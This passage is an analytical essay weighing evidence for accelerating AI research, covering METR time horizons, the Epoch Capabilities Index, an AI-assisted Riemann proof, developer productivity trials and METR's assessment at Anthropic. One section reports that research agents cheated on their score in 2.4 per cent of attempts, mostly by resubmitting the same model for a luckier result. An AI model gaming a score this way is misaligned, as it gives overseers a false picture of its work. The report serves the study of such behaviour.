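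The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a similar set of tests, *Tracking the economic singularity*, and updates it monthly. As of 1 July 2026, it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The mild ones were real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of the weight of information technology in the capital stock. Interest rates had been neutral in an earlier edition. The neutral indicators included output growth and both measures of productivity growth.

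The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It may rise while companies build up machines that don't yet produce much, but it might fall once machines drive growth and each unit of capital yields more and more output.

Six positive ratings out of 12 are more than chance would suggest. The lab rates an indicator mild or strong if its reading exceeds 80 per cent of the values simulated from earlier data, so about two or three of the 12 should get a positive rating even if nothing has changed. But several indicators overlap, so their ratings are not independent. The comparison also holds the earlier trend flat from 2010, so a rise that began before modern AI counts as evidence if it continues. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. Both fit a slow shift towards capital and software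 at least as well as they fit a sudden effect of AI.

### What a long series can establish

Garfinkel and Roodman agree that economic growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution. This refutes one objection to a singularity, that the world economy has always grown at about its present pace and therefore always will. A forecast that extended the slow growth of 1700 would have missed the rise, so a century and a half of steady growth in the leading economies cannot rule out another change.

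However, a curve cannot show that its cause will persist. Von Foerster's formula described two thousand years of population growth but failed within a lifetime because families changed their behaviour. Extrapolations of AI progress could fail in the same way if investment runs short, research becomes harder, or governments restrain development.

Growth rates also reveal a break much sooner than totals do. World population growth peaked in 1968, but the number of people did not fall behind the formula until about 1993. For 25 years, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought population was still following the formula toward infinity. In AI, too, a slowdown would show up as a lengthening doubling time even if scores were still setting records.

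## Trends in AI test scores

The most closely watched doubling time in AI is that of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. If AI progress is accelerating (step 1), the horizon's doubling time should keep shrinking. If AI will soon be able to do AI research (step 2), the horizon should approach the length of real research projects.

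### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into classes. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the rest of the procedure. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it could not get enough valid times, so it used an expert's figure instead. It then runs each AI system several times on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

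log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

On METR's earlier task set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the fitted curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so Opus 4.5 would complete about 60 per cent of tasks half as long as its 50 per cent horizon and about 40 per cent of tasks twice as long.

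METR does not use the AI systems' release dates in the fit. It adds them only when it draws the chart, so the exponential trend in the chart is not built into the method.

### The series and its doubling times

The table uses the rounded figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy Lee. The last row comes from fasterplease's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

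| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours, at the edge of METR's range | too uncertain to calculate |

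The doubling times get shorter down the column, as they must if progress is accelerating, but the last one is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, longer than in 2023 and 2024. If it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be about six weeks.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few to show where its ability ended. Mythos Preview reached the edge of the range about three months after METR introduced the enlarged set.

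Published doubling times also depend on the starting year and the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 165 days with its old task set and 131 days with the new one. It also found doubling times of about 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The models themselves had not changed between the two task sets, but the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent, which made the trend line steeper.

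Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, its long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

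Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range. Correcting for this would probably make progress before 2025 look slower and the speed-up since then look larger.

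In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, examined whether the pace changed again in 2026. He noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50 per cent success but on or slightly below it at 80 per cent. He predicted that Mythos Preview would reach about 6 hours at 80 per cent, which he counted as six months of progress in two. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the measured figure as 4 hours, which is less than Todd predicted but four times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. Horizons are good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before, but too few hard tasks remain for them to show a further change in 2026.

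### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the earlier set.

Some AI abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. But AI models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' job. Its staff scored the designs and found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

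The gap is probably due to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised the way researchers test AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

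The finding bears directly on step 2, since designing a useful test is ordinary work for an AI researcher. If the public models of late 2026 could not produce even one design that METR considered useful, they could not have taken over the whole job. However, the count of useful designs stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, so it gives little warning of when the first useful one will come.

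New tasks that are very long or open-ended make measurement harder. To time four attempts at a 100-hour task, METR would have to pay for 400 hours of skilled work, or ten working weeks, to get one data point. This cost encourages evaluators to estimate times instead, as they had already done for more than a quarter of the shorter tasks. Open-ended tasks need human judges, who are slower than a scoring program and may disagree with one another.

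### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids some of these difficulties because it draws on many tests, 37 by Todd's count. Its statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty. The further a system's ability exceeds a test's difficulty, the higher its predicted score. Epoch AI can therefore compare systems that took different tests, and can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the index has no natural unit. Unlike a task length of 12 hours, a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

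In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, so the two measures roughly agree.

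The index shows one change in growth rate but no clear second one. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch later estimated that the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If growth had accelerated continuously, this estimate would have been higher than the earlier one.

Mythos Preview looked like an exception when Anthropic announced it, but it was ahead only of Anthropic's own previous trend and roughly on the trend for the industry, which is what one would expect from a company catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months, while Todd cites outside estimates that put the model on the ECI trend. A reader of Todd's post explained that both comparisons used the same Anthropic scores, which an outsider had converted to Epoch's scale. Gary Marcus used the ECI comparison in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to argue that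 the alarm was premature.

Zvi Mowshowitz believes that AI progress is accelerating, but he accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The case for a further speed-up in 2026 draws on unreleased models. METR included these when it found Anthropic's index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Public scores would show such a speed-up late, because outsiders can test a model only after its release.

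### The mathematics results of 2026

AI systems cannot solve open problems in mathematics by remembering the answer, so these problems make a useful test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. On the day of the announcement, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted papers on the breakdown of related equations.

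On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made the larger claim that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on one line, which would imply that prime numbers are distributed roughly as evenly as possible. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

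Reports conflict on the proof's status mainly because they date from different days. On 20 November, International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* correctly described it as unverified. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said the checks would probably take weeks. It also explained that running Lean would not be enough, because the program confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis.

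After a day of checks, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, and worked on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

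The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version, on which many other results in number theory depend. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand.

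Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the general approach, adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a similar problem in 1969. He credits Claude with crucial technical steps and says it far outpaced him near the end. He used an internal version of Claude, so the proof does not count towards the record of public models.

The proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute original work of the highest difficulty when a person sets the direction and a computer can check the result. For step 2, it doesn't show whether AI can decide what is worth doing when no program can grade the answer, which is the part of research that METR's new tasks test. It also provides little evidence about step 1, because a single result shows how capable AI has become but not how fast it is improving, which requires a series of comparable measurements.

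### Objections to test scores, and replies

Critics of METR's chart complain most often that its tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes carry a lasting penalty. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers.

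Horizons measured on tidy tasks have some bearing on AI research, because much of that research consists of programming tasks that a computer can check. But they clearly do not carry over directly to real work. METR's horizon for the best public models passed 12 hours by the spring, yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed only 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks in October.

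Developers can also train towards the tests without cheating. If they reward models for solving thousands of small programming problems that a computer can score, the models will improve most on tests made of such problems, and a rising score will overstate the improvement elsewhere. The Riemann proof counters the cruder claim that models only repeat solutions from their training data, but it does not resolve this problem, because a computer can also score every attempt in formal mathematics. The best available response is to keep writing unfamiliar tests, as METR did in November, and to see whether the models improve on those too.

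Marcus adds that many recent gains may come from tools around the neural network, such as code interpreters and checking programs, rather than from larger networks. The source of the gains doesn't matter for automating research, but it does matter for extrapolating them, because a company can connect a model to a code interpreter only once.

Witkin also considers 50 per cent success a low standard. A worker who failed at half of all assignments would not keep the job, and AI models were still far from exhausting METR's tasks at 80 or 95 per cent. However, he notes that the rate of improvement is similar at 80 per cent, so a stricter standard delays each milestone without removing the trend.

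A system that succeeds half the time can also be very useful when its results are easy to check. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because repeated attempts by the same system tend to fail together. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this in their statistics. Repeated attempts don't help if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

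As with chess ratings, the choice of scale also matters. If Epoch stretched the upper end of the ECI, steady progress would turn into acceleration. Equal ratios of human working time are not equal steps in difficulty, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows, although working time seems less arbitrary because everyone knows what an hour is. A change of slope is more convincing when it appears on several scales built in different ways. The speed-up around 2024 appears on both METR's scale and Epoch's, though both have the weakness that most of their tests have answers a computer can check.

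### Straight lines and infinite horizons

METR draws its chart on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a straight line means exponential growth. The line may have bent around 2024 and then run straight again, which would still be exponential growth, whereas a hyperbola would keep bending upwards.

Even a curve that did so would be ambiguous, because a time horizon can reach infinity without a singularity. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, reasoning that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader of his post replied that this doesn't hold for people, since a junior programmer who handles tasks of a few weeks may still be unable to lead a project of several years. But if the expectation is right and an AI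 system comes to complete at least half of the tasks at every length, its 50 per cent horizon will be infinite by definition, even if the system improved only a little that year.

Steady exponential growth can still bring step 2 close, without any acceleration. If the 50 per cent horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027 and a working year of about 2,000 hours in August 2028. These dates assume the trend holds for seven more doublings, and they apply to tidy tasks at a 50 per cent success rate.

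## Experiments on AI doing research and programming

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an AI system can complete alone, but not how much faster skilled people work with AI. Randomised trials measure that directly by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for. Other experiments give AI agents a research problem and compare the results with human work, which is the closest available test of step 2.

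### Trials with professional programmers

The best-known trial is reported in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Tasks with AI allowed took 19 per cent longer than those without.

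The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent. The programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to distrust later figures based on asking staff how much AI speeds them up.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The participants knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and more than half of the programmers had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five had contributed, and could not determine whether ten others had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its horizons to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in the given time. An AI system at that level may be little help to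 someone with five years' experience of the same code.

Cui and colleagues found a gain in larger trials of an older kind of tool, an assistant that suggests how to complete a piece of code. They ran three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, some of whom got the assistant. Those with access finished about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026). But the experiments counted finished tasks without measuring the quality of the work, as Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) points out. Becker and colleagues had avoided such counts because people can split one job into several smaller ones. The two findings are compatible because they concern different people, tools and measures.

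METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

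The returning programmers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year, but both new intervals include no effect. The second trial also had a serious selection problem. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

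Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten seven of them by 5 per cent and the other three by 80 per cent. AI would then cut the total time by about 28 per cent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 5 per cent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and calls the data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. The first trial had this problem too. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

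An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the speed-up at about 6 per cent overall, and at about 20 per cent under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Both figures are far below a doubling of speed, but they describe the tools of 2025. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the effect grows. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

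### Research tasks with a fixed score

METR's RE-Bench was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts on research work. Both work on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, and a program scores their results. In METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets grew, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

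Anthropic repeats a similar test with every model it releases. It gives Claude the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results are strong evidence of progress on one well-defined kind of work, but they don't show how much faster a person could make the code in a month. The multiple also exaggerates the change in one respect, because a threefold speed-up already removes 67 per cent of the running time and a 52-fold one removes 98 per cent. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is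 not a speed-up of real training.

METR's test of AI agents on training a small language model shows how much the starting point matters. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train such a model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR started six AI models from a late stage of the contest and let each run spend up to $10,000. Gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

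METR (2026) summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become better value than agents. It estimates, very roughly, that people need $2,500 of labour for each further 1 per cent. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the agents were competitive only on small budgets.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of AI agents on safety research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to invent training methods to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models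 up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and a single attempt, so they could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four or five human ideas would score about one above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

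Their other comparison is fairer. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results, so agents seem able to do without an expert's initial direction on problems with a quick and reliable score. Such a score also gives agents an incentive to cheat. They did so in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

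Much safety research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated work on hard-to-check problems could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Success on the ten faults is no evidence against that, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already knew how to measure.

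### Whole projects without a score

Researchers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used more demanding judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when new data differ from training data. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1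 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and never started over. The agents' own automated reviewer rejected every draft, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

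Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures, though this agent used up its money in just over two days. The sample is still tiny. Agents that succeeded half the time would fail two out of two projects a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team's core members are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered expected, wrongly, that the agents would get stuck on engineering errors.

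Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues, so the model's general ability cannot explain why one went so much better. The obvious difference is that the safety agents got feedback in the form of a score after every half-hour of training and could keep any change that raised it, while the NeurIPS agents had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment.

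### Research taste

Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. It covers choosing a problem, choosing experiments before anyone knows their results, and recognising when to give up. Tests of AI research differ in how much of this judgement they can measure. Tests such as RE-Bench do not measure the ability to choose a problem, because they supply one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on a fixed problem. It separated the researcher's role from the programmer's so that coding skill would not affect the score. It compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Its measure of how efficiently a model's experiments improve results had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. That is a striking acceleration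 in a skill that matters for step 2, but the faster pace has lasted for only about three doublings so far. The progress came from shallow or moderate optimisation, not novel ideas.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments in real work when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, in a mix of the two kinds of moment, Claude's suggestions would be preferred more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the moments were detours.

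Agents had more freedom in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). In October, Kanke gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. An agent's first choice was the most valuable of its five proposals in 38 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for a random pick. However, Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the first experiment the agent had written down. He did not compare the agents with people, who might rank their own ideas just as poorly.

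In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. On ideas, the proposals matched those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This measure would penalise an AI with better taste than the field, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals unlike any human paper. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are small, cheap versions, so stronger models might do better.

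Expert ratings also have a weakness, because only results can show whether a choice was good. In an earlier trial that Kanke describes, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

Developers may still be able to train taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used the recorded outcomes of long tasks to teach a model which of two directions had worked better. The trained model's advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent on tasks new to the adviser. Kirgis and colleagues likewise note that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could supply the missing score for reinforcement learning. Their own reviewer rejected everything it was given, but both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether it can recognise good work.

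### From one task to a research programme

The 52-fold figure describes how much faster Claude's code runs, not how much faster a researcher works. If running such code takes up a tenth of a project's time, making it 52 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 10 per cent. The rest of the project, which AI has not sped up, limits the gain. The gain is also hard to repeat because the next project starts from the improved code. METR's agents similarly started from a contest that people had already optimised.

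Much of the effort in a research programme also goes into ideas that fail. Two leading contributors to the NanoGPT contest told METR that they had spent most of their time on such ideas. If an agent tests ideas quickly but chooses them no better than researchers do, it saves labour, but each failed idea still uses computing power.

However, *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* points out that when programming takes less effort, researchers can test ambitious ideas that they would otherwise have abandoned as too much work. A trial that times a fixed list of tasks does not measure this benefit.

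How much the lack of taste matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In that case agents could speed up AI research a great deal while people still chose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work depends on open-ended research. But in the strong form of recursive self-improvement, agents would have to choose the direction without human researchers. Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed research budget to divide among their own experiments and letting them revise the division after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, so that their choices could be compared with the agents' choices.

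## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Any speed-up of AI research should show up in the companies' own records before it shows up in public test scores. These records also cover whole research programmes, including how much each model improved on the last, how many people and chips were needed, and which parts of the work AI did. Outsiders had seen little of this before METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

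### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

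METR saw test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, training compute, spending on AI agents, and measurements of how efficiently Anthropic's training used chips and data. According to thezvi, which reproduces METR's list, METR also saw internal documents on research that agents had done by themselves. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else there about measuring this kind of acceleration. They could explain the data well, but METR was partly relying on Anthropic's specialists to check the company's own estimates.

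METR had reasons to expect little acceleration, according to its text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, a clear change of pace would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. But after seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and the team still disagreed somewhat. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade.

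### The test scores behind the estimate

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, such as which tests and models to include. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the alternatives came out close to a doubling, so 1.1 is an extreme result.

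The estimate also depends on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes the newest models, as Infobae explains. Each estimate compares the period since late 2025 with the years before it, using more data than the last, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in published estimates doesn't mean that progress sped up by a quarter within a few weeks.

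When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that scores for Anthropic's early models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, in which case the 1.4 would be too low. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

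METR thinks the index could overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice. Rodriguez notes that the rise in AI's scores on mathematics tests has hardly sped up, although AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

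### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The simplest explanation would be that training compute began growing faster. It was already growing before October 2025, so growth at the same rate would not make the line steeper. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. At that rate, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the extra 9 points would require two more doublings a year than before. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, is confident that no such change in compute growth caused the acceleration.

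Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This could be true even if METR is right about compute, because companies increase the size of their largest runs in steps. A big step soon after October 2025 would make the line steeper for a year even if the average growth of compute had not changed.

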